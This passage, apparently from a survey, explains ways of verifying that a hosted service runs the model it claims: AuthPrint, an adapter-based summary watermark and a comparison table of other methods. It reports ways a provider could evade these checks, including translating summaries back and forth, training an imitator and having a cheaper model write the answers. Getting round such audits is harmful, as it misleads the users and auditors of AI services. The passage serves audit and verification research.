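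They also tested forgery by making tiny changes to a substitute's images until the images passed. This worked every time against two detectors without secrets, but never against AuthPrint. However, the attacker had to guess what the secret network looked like, and Yao and Juarez expect the attack would succeed if the network or the positions leaked.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the secret into a language model's output. Some services show users a summary of the model's hidden reasoning next to the answer. For each model, the auditor secretly chooses about 30% of the tokens in its vocabulary and trains an adapter, a small add-on to the weights, that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes summaries. To check a summary, the auditor counts the favoured tokens and calculates how many standard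 deviations the count is from the average for genuine summaries of the same length. If genuine summaries average 110 favoured tokens with a standard deviation of 10, a summary with 70 scores −4 and would probably fail.

The provider must use the adapter, but the threat model assumes that it can't read the adapter's weights, the token lists or the key. The auditor needs access to each model beforehand and later sees only the claimed name and the summary. The method was tested on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With false accusations held to 1%, it caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, and the worst result for any pair of models was 87.4%.

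Detection was less reliable against deliberate evasion. When Zhang and colleagues translated the summaries into another language and back, average detection on mathematics problems fell to 79%. When they trained a substitute model on genuine summaries, up to 62.9% of its imitations passed the check. A more basic weakness is that the test covers only the summary, so a provider could pass it by having the claimed model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

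### Comparison with embedding similarity

| Method | Access the checker needs | Cooperation the provider must give | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Endpoint answers and reference answers | None for open models | The answers resemble the audited model's | Close derivatives; swaps on unprobed requests |
| Hash or signature | The model's files | Hand over the files | The files are the audited ones | Which model answers users; prompts, filters and tools |
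| Remote attestation | Signed report and audited hash | Use enclaves and approved software | The audited weights were loaded for this session | Flaws in the hardware; anything outside the enclave |
| Proof of inference | Proof, prompt, answer and commitment | Serve a provable version and compute proofs | The committed weights fit the answer | Whether those weights are the audited ones; filters and tools |
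| Recomputation | Weights, full prompt and usually the seed | Supply records of the calculation | The answer fits the audited weights within a tolerance | Changes within the tolerance; filters and tools |
| AuthPrint | Images and the auditor's secrets | Answer honestly during certification | The image resembles the audited generator's | Varied prompts; moderate quantization |
| Summary-channel method | Summaries and the auditor's key | Use the auditor's adapter | The summary fits the claimed model | Who wrote the answer; imitated summaries |

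Embedding similarity needs the least from the provider and gives the weakest guarantee. It is still useful when a provider refuses to install anything, and it can be the only option for an outsider.

System prompts, filters and tools need separate treatment under every method. Attestation can cover a system prompt or filter that is part of the software the processor measures, and Song's design commits the provider to its hidden prompts as well as its weights. Neither can show that a website or database the model used returned true information. A new system prompt may change the result of an embedding check, but the check can't reliably distinguish it from a new model.

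Even perfect proof that the deployed model is the audited one does not show that the audit was good. In the system of Schnabl and colleagues, users can confirm which tests produced the model's score, but a high score on an easy test would carry an equally valid signature.
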